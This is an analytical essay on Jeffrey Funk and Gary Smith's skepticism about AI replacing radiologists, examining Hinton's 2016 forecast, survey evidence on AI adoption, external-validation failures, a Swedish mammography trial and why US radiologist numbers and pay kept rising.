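# Jeffrey Funk's skepticism about AI replacing radiologists and other professionals

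## Jeffrey Funk, Gary Smith and the forecasts they dispute

Jeffrey Funk is a technology consultant and retired professor who argues that forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) replacing skilled workers keep failing, and that investors and governments waste money by acting on them. He often writes with Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College in California and the author of *The AI Delusion*. Radiology is the main test case. Radiologists are physicians who specialize in medical imaging. Diagnostic radiologists mainly interpret scans, while interventional radiologists also carry out image-guided procedures. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize in Physics, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would soon outperform them. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which learn patterns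 from large numbers of examples. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

### Who Funk and Smith are

Funk was initially optimistic about AI. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1984 with a dissertation on the economics of robots, when engineers hoped that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, would make robots cheap to program. In the Mind Matters podcast interview *The State of Innovation and the Impact of AI*, he recalled thinking that robots would take over the world and assuming, because his professors told him so, that much of what excites people today would be on sale by 1990. He later held professorships at Pennsylvania State University, at Hitotsubashi and Kobe universities in Japan, and at the National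 University of Singapore.

Funk is not skeptical of technology in general. His conference biography, COSM's *Jeffrey Lee Funk*, credits him with spotting the potential of smartphones in Japan around 2000 and with urging mobile operators to focus on apps three years before the iPhone. He objects to the evidence behind optimistic books on AI and robots. In the interview, he said these books drew on academic papers, patents and the existence of start-ups, but their authors never asked whether the start-ups were succeeding and had happy customers.

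Funk has published in Slate, Scientific American, IEEE Spectrum, Quartz, Fast Company and MarketWatch. He and Smith also write for Mind Matters, which, according to its *About* page, belongs to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute in Seattle. The mission statement in the Bradley Center's *About the Center* commits it to studying AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and in a briefing paper the Bradley Center (2018) described humans as "forever remaining exceptional in the face of machines". Because Mind Matters has already taken a position on whether machines can match humans, it is unlikely to press its contributors hard on that question, so their facts need checking elsewhere. But Funk and Smith do not share the doctrine, at least in print. They argue from markets and track records, and in 2021 they wrote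 that computers may someday rival human intelligence.

### What Hinton said in 2016

Hinton spoke in Toronto, at a conference that the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers extraordinary confidence, an argument that seemed compelling at the time, and no pushback from the two other AI researchers on stage, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton. The video shows Sutton nodding, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

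"People should stop training radiologists now," Hinton said. It was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than they did. He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff and has not yet looked down. Many retellings stop there, but Hinton added a hedge, which a radiology resident quoted in The New Republic in 2024: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The hedge matters for scoring. It moves the deadline from 2021 to November 2026, as a commenter pointed out in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*

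The statement combines a claim about capability (deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, or ten), a piece of advice (stop training them) and an implied forecast about jobs (there will be little work for them). Researchers can test the capability claim by giving software and physicians the same scans. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some programs now interpret images at least as well as trained radiologists. The jobs forecast also depends on other factors, such as how many scans doctors order, who may sign a report, and how much of their day radiologists spend on work other than reading scans.

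AI can get better at reading scans without reducing the demand for radiologists. The reading time a hospital needs equals the number of scans multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Suppose software halves the minutes, and doctors respond to faster and cheaper reading by ordering two and a half times as many scans. The hospital then needs 25% more radiologist time, even though the software works as promised. Employment could also fall without any help from AI, if insurers paid less for each scan.

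Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists concerns a longer period than either forecast. After college, a US radiologist spends four years in medical school, a preliminary year in general medicine, four years in residency and one or two in a fellowship. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would therefore finish in 2026 or 2027 and then expect to work for decades, so the advice might have been sound even if machines had taken fifteen years to reach the predicted ability. It might also have been bad advice even if the machines had reached it on schedule, because surplus specialists can move into other medical work, while a country that closes its training programs needs a decade to rebuild the supply. Gans makes much the same distinction between Hinton's claim about capability, which lay within his expertise, and his call to stop training, which depended on many things outside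 it.

### What Hinton has conceded

Hinton has revised the forecast more than once. In 2023 he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, according to The New Republic's contributor, who complained that people can always update such predictions, however often they fail. The best-known revision came in May 2025, when Lohr (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that Hinton now thought he had spoken too broadly. Hinton said he had meant only image analysis but had not made that clear, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images within a few years.

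"Wrong on timing" is hard to test without a new date, and Hinton gave a rough one two months later. In an onstage interview, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he was off by "about a factor of three", though he declined to be held to that number. That would extend his forecast from five years to fifteen, ending in 2031. He blamed the error partly on the medical profession's conservatism.

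Hinton's 2025 explanation, that he had meant only image analysis, makes his forecast about AI's capability easier to defend but undermines his advice about training radiologists, who also advise surgeons, talk to patients and carry out procedures. He was franker in June 2026, when he called it a bad prediction in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) and said that he had known too little about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree who did not particularly like people and took a job only interpreting scans. He had also failed to see that cheaper reading would lead to more scanning. This account explains his 2016 advice better than the 2025 one does, since someone who thinks radiologists only read scans would expect better software to replace them. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually,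 with radiologists helping on a few tricky cases.

### "Why A.I. Moonshots Miss"

By then, Funk and Smith had assembled a much longer record of such misses. Their essay *Why A.I. Moonshots Miss* appeared in Slate on May 4, 2021, and The Wire Science later republished it. They use "moonshot" to mean a wildly ambitious project with little chance of a quick payoff, and they count the whole attempt to match the human brain as one.

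A team from Georgetown University and IBM expected in 1954 to perfect machine translation in three to five years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, told Life magazine to expect a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The Lighthill report, commissioned by a British research council, found in 1973 that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Funding fell sharply, recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, and then fell sharply again. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised to reverse-engineer the human brain within a decade, but he did not succeed.

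Funk and Smith rely mainly on two of their modern cases. The first is Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and was then supposed to transform health care. The consultancy McKinsey, swayed by IBM's boasts, predicted that nurses would become 30–50% more productive and that health care costs would fall by 5–9%. By 2019 a writer in IEEE Spectrum had concluded that Watson "overpromised and underdelivered", and IBM soon withdrew it from drug discovery. Smith argued that year that computers cannot tell which of their outputs are relevant, and Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost* repeats his argument. The second case is the self-driving car. Funk and Smith described an industry in retreat, with layoffs and bankruptcies among start-ups in 2020, Uber selling its autonomous-driving unit late that year, and an MIT task force predicting that fully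 driverless systems would need at least a decade to spread over large areas.

Funk and Smith gave a technical reason for the pattern as well as a historical one. They argued that winning at Go or *Jeopardy!* is far easier than handling words, images, patients or traffic because algorithms fit equations to data without understanding what the data describe. One image-recognition program labeled a set of black and yellow stripes a school bus with 99% confidence, although the picture had no wheels, doors or windshield.

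Funk and Smith contrasted the moonshots with technologies that started small. Manufacturers put transistors in hearing aids and radios before computers, and light-emitting diodes in calculators and dashboards long before lamps. Solar cells powered satellites decades before they powered homes. Each spread from its niche as prices fell and performance improved. They recommended the same route for AI, and pointed to warehouse robots, medical voice transcription and software that automates routine office transactions. By the same reasoning, self-driving vehicles belonged in mines, factories and campuses until the technology was proven.

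### How the examples have held up

Funk and Smith were right about Watson. IBM sold its health care data and analytics business to an investment firm in 2022, and the business had produced none of the gains McKinsey forecast.

Funk and Smith's skepticism fared worse on protein folding. Biologists had spent half a century trying to work out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in 2020 that its AlphaFold program could predict most such shapes accurately. In their essay, Funk and Smith quoted a structural biologist who called the idea that protein folding had been solved "laughable" and said that nobody in the field would care until DeepMind shared its code. DeepMind released the code in July 2021, about ten weeks after the essay appeared. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize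 in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. The biologist's objection to the word "solved" is defensible, because AlphaFold predicts the finished shape and does not explain how the chain folds into it. But the biologist was wrong about whether the work mattered. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* recounts that the quotation appeared beside a similar complaint from the computational genomics researcher Benjamin Haibe-Kains, who called a Google paper on breast cancer screening more an advertisement than science. Haibe-Kains was objecting to missing methods and code, which are a good reason to withhold belief in a result but only a weak reason to expect it to fail.

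Robotaxis are a mixed case. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles and found a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

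Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Funk and Smith's literal claim, that a robotaxi able to go anywhere in any weather remained elusive, is still true, and the MIT task force's decade has four years left. But the picture of an industry in retreat is out of date, and so is the advice to stay off crowded public roads. Waymo's city-by-city growth looks rather like the niche strategy that Funk and Smith recommend, although it took place on public roads.

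Funk and Smith also listed humanlike text among the moonshots that they said economic forecasters had wrongly counted on. OpenAI released ChatGPT eighteen months later. Robert Marks, director of the Bradley Center, told Funk in the podcast interview that it had done a pretty good job of rewriting his clunky drafts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is still open. Funk and Smith suggested that he was moving the date toward 2045, but 2045 is his date for a later event, the "singularity", and he has kept 2029 for human-level intelligence. By July 2025 Hinton was saying that his big fear was superintelligence arriving in 2029.

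### What a list of failures can show

Funk and Smith chose their cases knowing the outcomes, and they chose mostly failures. Their list cannot yield a failure rate because it doesn't count all the dated forecasts people have made about AI, including those that came true. Fifteen failures would produce the same essay whether they came from sixteen forecasts or five hundred. The examples of niche technologies are skewed toward success instead. Transistors and solar cells are on the list because they grew, while the many products that began in a niche and stayed there are absent. The "moonshot" category also biases the count toward failure, since a project with little chance of a quick payoff will by definition tend to miss a near deadline.

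The list does establish the narrower point that founders of the field, speaking with complete confidence about their own subject, have been wrong by decades, so a forecaster's eminence is a poor reason to accept a date. Broader histories support this. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, surveys the field from the 1950s to the early 2000s and finds disappointment to be the main theme, apart from a brief boom in expert systems, as methods that impressed in the laboratory failed to scale up.

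The main dispute is over how much the old failures count against present systems. An optimist can reply that expert systems ran on hand-written rules, so their collapse is weak evidence about networks that learn from data. In the podcast interview, Funk answered that neural networks are old too. He argued that they became practical only because computing kept getting cheaper, and that larger models would become very expensive now that the fall in computing prices was stalling. This argument is better than the list of old failures because it includes a cause and a prediction that can be tested. But it does not account for AI's success in predicting protein structures and producing humanlike text.

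The list also doesn't distinguish forecasts that come true late from those that never do. Machine translation missed its 1950s deadline by about half a century and is now an ordinary product. A medical student choosing a specialty in 2016 would have had reason to decide differently depending on whether a forecast was ten years early or simply false. Pessimistic forecasts can fail too, and a fair record would count "laughable" as a failed forecast alongside Minsky's three to eight years.

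## Why Funk and Smith said AI was failing in radiology, and how it performs now

In June 2021, a month after the moonshots essay, Funk and Smith argued in the business site Quartz that AI had "overpromised and under delivered" in radiology, the field where Hinton had been most confident in it. Many well-informed people still agreed with Hinton. In May, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had told The Guardian that some medical specialties were clearly in danger of being replaced, at least in diagnosis, and Mind Matters cited Funk and Smith against him.

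Funk and Smith wrote that few radiologists used AI because it performed inconsistently. Software that does well on a test often does worse in a different hospital, they argued, because it matches patterns of pixels without understanding what a picture shows. Even if they are wrong about understanding, software might well perform worse on new scanners.

### How many radiologists used AI

Funk and Smith took their figures from a survey that the American College of Radiology (ACR) ran in spring 2020. About 33% of radiologists reported using AI of any kind. Together they used 40 of the more than 80 algorithms that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale, plus 27 tools built in-house. Of these tools, 34% interpreted images, while the others managed worklists, enhanced images, took measurements or helped run the department. Funk and Smith concluded that only about 11% of radiologists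 used AI to interpret images in clinical practice.

The 11% appears to be 33% multiplied by 34%, which mixes a share of people with a share of tools. Suppose 33 of every 100 radiologists use AI, and each has one program that interprets scans and two that organize the workday. A third of the tools interpret scans, but all 33 radiologists use AI for interpretation.

Ridley's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* allows a better estimate, because it lists image interpretation as 52% of reported uses. The five categories add up to almost exactly 100%, so they too are probably shares of uses, not people. Multiplying 33.5% by 52% gives about 17%. If no respondent counted interpretation twice, this is the minimum, because there cannot be fewer uses than users. The maximum is the full 33.5%.

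Even these bounds are uncertain. Of the 1,861 respondents, only 493 (26.5%) said they used AI, so the published 33.5% must be a share of the roughly 1,470 people who answered that question. The ACR's researchers also suspected that many respondents had counted older computer aids for mammography as AI, which would make the real figure lower. Funk and Smith were right that only a minority of radiologists used AI to read scans in 2020, but the survey does not support their figure of 11%.

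The same survey pointed to steady growth in AI use. About 72% of the radiologists who did not use AI had no plans to buy it, as Funk and Smith reported, but about 20% planned to do so within five years. Those planning to buy it were about 13% of all radiologists, so if they all did and no current users stopped, the share using AI would rise from 33% to about 46% by 2025. That is close to the 48% found in one 2024 investigation, according to Deena Mousa's essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress.

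Other surveys also show growth, though they count different things. In a survey by the research firm KLAS, reported by Healthcare Dive, more than half of health care organizations had started using AI for at least one imaging purpose, compared with 17% that were using or piloting it in 2018. Pew Charitable Trusts' *AI landscape analysis weighted topline* (2025), based on a 2022 hospital survey, reports that 32% of US hospitals used AI to interpret images in clinical care and 16% used it for workflow. Pew's *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports AI use at 54% of large hospitals and 35% of small ones. A hospital counts as a user even if only one department runs one program, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many scans AI helps to read.

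AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* describes a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI, up from 38% in 2023. This is the highest figure for AI use but the least relevant to radiology, because the physicians mostly used AI to summarize research and write clinical notes. Even among respondents who were piloting or deploying AI in radiology, only 19% reported a high degree of success in a 2025 survey that Works in Progress cites.

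### Whether poor performance explains the slow start

Funk and Smith blamed slow adoption on poor performance. Only 5.7% of the radiologists using AI said it always worked, and 94% reported inconsistent results. But these answers came from people who had adopted AI, so they cannot directly explain why others had not. Ridley reported that among radiologists who did not use AI, 80% saw no benefit in it, and 31% could not justify the expense or had no say in the purchase. Some worried that it would slow them down. Seeing no benefit may partly reflect doubts about accuracy, but it could equally mean that a program found things the radiologist would have found anyway.

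Requiring software to always work is also a severe test. Everyone who answered either reported inconsistency (461 users) or said the software always worked (28), so the 94% includes users whose program erred only occasionally. Radiologists would fail the same test, since their average error rate is estimated at 3 to 5%, according to Knowable Magazine. Funk and Smith left out that most users were satisfied with AI and thought it valuable to their patients. They also omitted a finding that could have strengthened their case, that 95% of users would not trust the software to run without a physician.

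The newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, computer scientist Andrew Ng's company, drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. Its article *Radiologists Eye AI* said "One-third down, two-thirds to go!" but warned that the count included older computer aids.

Some early adopters were enthusiastic. In the ACR Bulletin's *Thinking About AI?* (2021), Nina Kottler, an executive at the large US practice Radiology Partners, described its results with two triage programs, which move urgent scans up the queue. The practice found 2.4% more brain hemorrhages and 4.4% more blood clots in the lungs, and its radiologists became 11 or 12% more efficient. Kottler said they saved time on normal scans because they stopped searching for something subtle when a program that rarely raises false alarms found nothing. This is one practice's account of its own project, which is weaker evidence than a trial, but it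 came out in the same month as the Quartz article and does not fit the description of the revolution as "inert".

Smith sent the article to Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who proposed a different reason for the delay. In his post *ai-promised-to-revolutionize-radiology-but-so-far-its-failing* (2021), Gelman wrote that "AI will only get better, not worse," and with so much money in radiology he expected somebody to build a useful tool before long. But he knew from experience that a better method can go unused. Almost twenty years earlier, he and his colleagues had improved the analysis of serial dilution assays, a routine laboratory test in which technicians measure a sample at several strengths. Their method used valuable data that the standard software threw away. Seventeen years after publication, the paper had 61 citations and the machines still ran much the same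 software, because nobody had turned the method into a program that could handle all the problems in real data.

Gelman's method worked, so no one could blame its neglect on a failure to understand what the data described. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that a technology is poor. Gelman's explanation, unlike Funk and Smith's, gives reason to expect use to rise once companies have done the dull work of building products.

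### The older hospital down the street

Funk and Smith's best evidence about performance came from Ng. He described researchers who train a model on some scans from Stanford Hospital, test it on the rest, and publish a paper showing that it matches radiologists at spotting certain conditions. The same model performs significantly worse at an older hospital down the street, where the scanner is older and the technician follows a slightly different imaging protocol. A human radiologist can do fine at both hospitals. Ng called this problem the "proof-of-concept-to-production gap" and said that all of AI has it.

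Testing methods are partly to blame. When the training and test scans come from the same hospital, they share its machines, practices and patients. A model can then score well by relying on features that happen to accompany disease at that hospital but not elsewhere. External validation exposes this problem by testing the model on patients, scanners and hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

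To get clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), most developers only had to show that their software was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. According to the ACR Bulletin, 108 of the algorithms in the American College of Radiology's catalog in May 2021 had been cleared this way, and three had gone through a process for novel devices. None had passed the FDA's stricter approval process, although Funk and Smith, like many journalists, called the algorithms "approved".

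Later evidence has largely supported Ng. Mousa wrote in Works in Progress that a tool's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist described a program that labels surgical staples as hemorrhages because the staples leave bright streaks on the image.

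*Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which accuracy fell by up to 24% in external testing. Stogiannos and colleagues trace failures to unusual anatomy, rare diseases, earlier surgery, foreign objects and patients who moved in the scanner. In spinal CT scans, old fractures and bony growths caused errors in programs that look for new fractures. In many cases the programs did worse than radiologists, but they caught most of the fractures the radiologists had missed. Because Stogiannos and colleagues were looking for failures, their review shows how AI goes wrong but not how often, and both the 20-point and the 24% figures are worst cases.

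Their review also qualifies Gelman's remark that AI only gets better. The technology improves, but a particular program can get worse after a hospital installs it, as the scanners, the patients and the diseases in circulation change. In 2021, most cleared programs could not adapt to such changes because any significant modification required a new FDA review.

People disagree about whether more data will close the gap. A commenter on Gelman's blog thought the problem sounded very solvable, since companies needed only labeled scans from many hospitals. Another, who claimed training in both medicine and engineering, replied that more data was not the answer and that AI would not replace radiology for at least twenty years. Ng said the models needed a lot of work to reach production, which is a complaint about unfinished engineering. Funk and Smith used his remarks to support a stronger claim,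 that the models are fragile because of the way the algorithms work.

### The wagon test

Funk and Smith argued in their moonshots essay that algorithms fit data without understanding it, and they applied the same argument to pictures. A person who sees a wagon recognizes a box, wheels and a handle, whatever its color or orientation. An algorithm converts the pixels into numbers and looks for a mathematical match with pictures labeled "wagon". Funk and Smith wrote that it might as well return "nogaw", because it doesn't understand what the label means.

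One of them tested this with a picture of a wagon. The image-recognition program Clarifai labeled it a business with 98% confidence. A program from the software company Wolfram labeled the wagon a badminton racket. It changed the label to a cigar cutter when the tester colored the wagon red, and to a paper clip when the red wagon was on a 45-degree slope.

The third program, OpenAI's CLIP, chooses among labels that the user supplies. When the labels were "wagon", "sign", "goal posts" and "badminton racket", it gave "wagon" a probability of 0.03 and "goal posts" 0.80. When the alternatives to "wagon" were "cigar cutter", "paper clip" and "badminton racket", it gave "wagon" 0.12 and "cigar cutter" 0.64. Spelling "racket" as "racquet" changed the probabilities. When the only labels were "healthy brain" and "brain with tumor", CLIP gave "healthy brain" a probability of 0.76 for a white wagon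 and 0.80 for a red one.

The brain result sounds the most alarming, but it is the least informative because CLIP divides a total probability of 1 among the labels it is given. With two labels, both of them brains, it had to rate one at 50% or more whatever the picture showed. The other errors are real, and they show that small, irrelevant changes could cause the general-purpose programs of 2021 to make mistakes. But one wagon is a tiny sample, and none of these programs was a medical product trained to find one condition in one type of scan. The test gives reason to suspect that radiology software is brittle, but measuring how brittle requires trials on scans.

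The surgical staples are the closest hospital example to the wagon, because anyone who knows what a staple is would discount the streaks. Failures like this cluster where scans differ from the training data, as Funk and Smith's theory predicts. But Ng's more modest explanation predicts the same pattern, so the failures can't settle whether AI needs understanding or just more varied data.

The broader claim, that computers lack critical thinking and are not intelligent in any meaningful sense, has held up poorly. In May 2021, an article in Mind Matters listed questions it said AI could not answer, such as who was the American president in 1700 and what number comes before 10,000. Today's chatbots can handle both. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the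 proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Finding such a proof takes the kind of sustained, self-correcting reasoning that Funk and Smith said computers lacked.

The proof removes a general reason for thinking that machines could never do radiologists' work, but it doesn't show that AI is good at reading scans. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a faint shadow was cancer. The model that reasons about geometry is also a different system from the narrow programs that hospitals buy. Clinical trials are needed to measure how well AI reads scans now.

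### Mammograms, then and now

Breast screening has the longest record, and its early history supports the skeptics. In the 1990s, computer aids that marked suspicious spots on mammograms did well in trials. The FDA approved them in 1998, Medicare began paying for them in 2001, and by 2010 they were used on about 74% of US mammograms, according to Works in Progress. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that doctors at the seven clinics that had adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. The episode is a clear case of Ng's gap, and it is also a reason not to judge a technology by its popularity.

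A randomized trial tested modern AI in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. About 106,000 women took part. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software first rated each scan's risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the riskiest.

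Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. This measure matters because these cancers were either missed at screening or grew quickly, whereas a program can raise its detection rate by finding slow tumors that would never have caused harm. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, so the trial gives good evidence that AI-supported screening is no worse on this measure, but only weak evidence that it is better.

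Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. Most of that saving came from dropping the second reader. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so a hundred women require two hundred readings, and a 44% cut leaves 112. In the United States only one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

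This is much stronger evidence than anything available to Funk and Smith in 2021. The researchers tested the software on patients in an ordinary screening program and compared it with a demanding standard, so in this setting AI has worked in practice as well as in tests. But the result is weak evidence about other scans, such as abdominal ultrasound, because mammography is an unusually uniform task with an enormous supply of labeled images. Mousa notes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of radiology models but only a minority of the scans US hospitals perform. Most models look for a single finding in a single type of image.

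The Swedish software didn't work alone either. Knowable Magazine concluded in 2026 that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, but that the two still do better together. To explain why, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, imagines a program that finds 95% of the nodules in a set of lung scans and a radiologist who finds 90%. If their misses were unrelated, they would together miss only one nodule in 200.

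Radiologists get that benefit only if they know when to overrule the software, and doctors do not do this reliably. In a 2004 experiment with older computer aids, breast specialists who saw the software's prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts identified 68%. Many of those who saw the prompts seemed to assume that an unmarked film showed no cancer. The problem persists with newer programs. Even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when researchers showed them incorrect AI predictions.

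Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol therefore propose giving software and physicians separate roles instead of blending AI into everything a radiologist does. *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (Applied Radiology, 2025) reports that the blended approach has largely fallen short. The Swedish trial partly separated these roles. Software decided how many radiologists should read each mammogram, and at least one radiologist still read every scan.

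## Why the number of radiologists kept growing

Funk and Smith also argued that hospitals should have needed fewer radiologists if deep learning had done what Hinton expected. Their Quartz article reported that the number working in the United States instead rose by about 7% between 2015 and 2019, and that forecasters expected an existing shortage to get worse. They repeated the point in the New York Daily News on August 6, 2022, in a passage quoted in the Mind Matters article *Turns Out, Computers Are Not Vacuuming Up All Our Jobs*. They wrote that the number of radiologists had "gone up, not down" in six years and that billions of dollars of research had produced algorithms "not as good as human radiologists". Funk and Smith wanted developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of trying to replace them.

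The 2015–2019 figure is a poor test of Hinton's forecast because neither his advice nor imaging algorithms had had much time to affect the number of radiologists. The first doctors to choose radiology after his speech began their residencies in 2017 and were still training in 2019. The FDA had cleared its first imaging algorithm only in 2016.

### Jobs, pay and vacancies up to 2026

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active US radiologists rose 10% over ten years. That is about 1% a year, whereas Funk and Smith's 7% over four years is about 1.7% a year. If both figures described the same group, growth would have almost stopped after 2019. More likely they count different people, since totals vary with the treatment of trainees, part-time staff and semi-retired physicians. Growth at a single employer can also differ greatly from these figures. The Mayo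 Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% after Hinton's forecast, to more than 400, according to Lohr, but a prestigious hospital can expand by hiring from other hospitals.

Radiologists' pay has also risen. Deena Mousa's essay in Works in Progress put their average income at $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, so the increase after inflation was about a tenth. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year, which suggests the two averages come from consecutive annual surveys. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days.

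Rising pay and unfilled jobs are better evidence of demand than the headcount is. A profession can grow because too many people trained for it, but then pay tends to stagnate.

### Whether Hinton's forecast reduced the supply

Hinton's forecast might have kept some doctors out of the field and so contributed to the shortage that Funk and Smith cite against him. The physician Robert Wachter writes in *Premature Autopsy* that students came to see radiology as too risky, and that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency places in 2020.

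The official figures don't support this account. In the National Resident Matching Program's *Results and Data 2020 Main Residency Match* (2020), the 41% applies only to the 123 diagnostic radiology places that begin straight after medical school, and it counts only final-year students at schools that award the MD degree. Most radiologists enter through a larger group of 990 places that begin after a preliminary year. MD students took 66.7% of those places in 2020, compared with 67.3% in 2016. US graduates, including earlier graduates and doctors from osteopathic schools, took about 83% of all places in the two groups.

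More final-year MD students entered radiology in 2020 than in 2016, though some may have moved toward work that seemed safer from AI. The number entering diagnostic radiology fell from 754 to 710, while the number entering interventional radiology directly rose from 14 to 119. But interventional programs also increased their direct-entry places from 14 to 156, which could explain the shift without any fear of AI. The share of MD students applying to radiology had already fallen before Hinton spoke, from 5–7% in the 1990s to 3.8% by 2015, according to the commercial site Marit Health.

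The supply of new radiologists is limited more by the number of training places than by the number of applicants. Programs filled 97.7% of the 990 main places in 2020, so weaker interest would have changed which doctors trained but had little effect on how many. Hospitals also added places, although Hinton had advised against training more radiologists. Diagnostic and interventional programs together offered 1,183 places in 2016, 1,302 in 2020 and, according to AuntMinnie (2026), 1,513 in 2026. Many of the doctors in the added places have yet to finish training, which helps to explain why the workforce has grown more slowly than the programs.

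### More scans

Demand for scans has grown several times faster than the workforce. Marit Health reports that a study of 46.4 million examinations at 167 US practices found a 31% increase between early 2018 and early 2024, or 4.6% a year. Americans have grown older, and more of them have had health insurance since the Affordable Care Act, so much of the increase has nothing to do with AI. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* that in October 2026 the Neiman Institute, which studies health policy for radiology, was still rebutting claims that demand had declined.

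Faster reading can increase demand for imaging. Mousa compares AI with the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year of the change, yet the hospital laid off no radiologists. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient leaving the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Once results came back quickly, doctors found new uses for scans, such as whole-body CT for accident victims. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

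In the comments at Works in Progress, a radiologist who otherwise praised the essay objected that CT and MRI use had been climbing long before hospitals went digital. If so, the 60% rise was partly the continuation of an older trend. The Vancouver figures still show that productivity can jump sharply without radiologists losing their jobs, but they don't show how much of the later demand came from that jump.

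### The rest of the job

Mousa's other explanation for the growth in jobs is that reading scans takes up only part of a radiologist's day. She cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking orders and scanning instructions.

Suppose that AI halves reading time and changes nothing else. If reading takes 36% of working time, each scan needs 18% less labor. A hospital that needed 100 radiologists now needs 82 for the same number of scans. It needs 100 again once the number of scans has risen by 22%, because 1 divided by 0.82 is about 1.22. At 4.6% growth a year, that takes between four and five years.

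The result depends heavily on the 36% figure. A commenter on Mousa's essay at Works in Progress pointed out that the average includes radiologists who teach or carry out procedures, and that even meals count as working time. Few people expect AI to take over procedures soon, but Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that half of US radiologists did no interventional work in 2023, up from a third in 2008. It is easier to believe that radiologists who mainly read scans spend two-thirds or more of their working time doing so.

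| Share of time spent reading | Labor saved per scan if AI halves reading time | Extra scans needed to restore employment | Years of growth at 4.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 18% | 22% | about 4½ |
| 67% | 33% | 50% | about 9 |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | about 11 |

If radiologists spent 80% of their working time reading scans, suddenly halving reading time would leave hospitals with too many radiologists for a decade. Radiologists who spend more of their time on other work are therefore much better protected.

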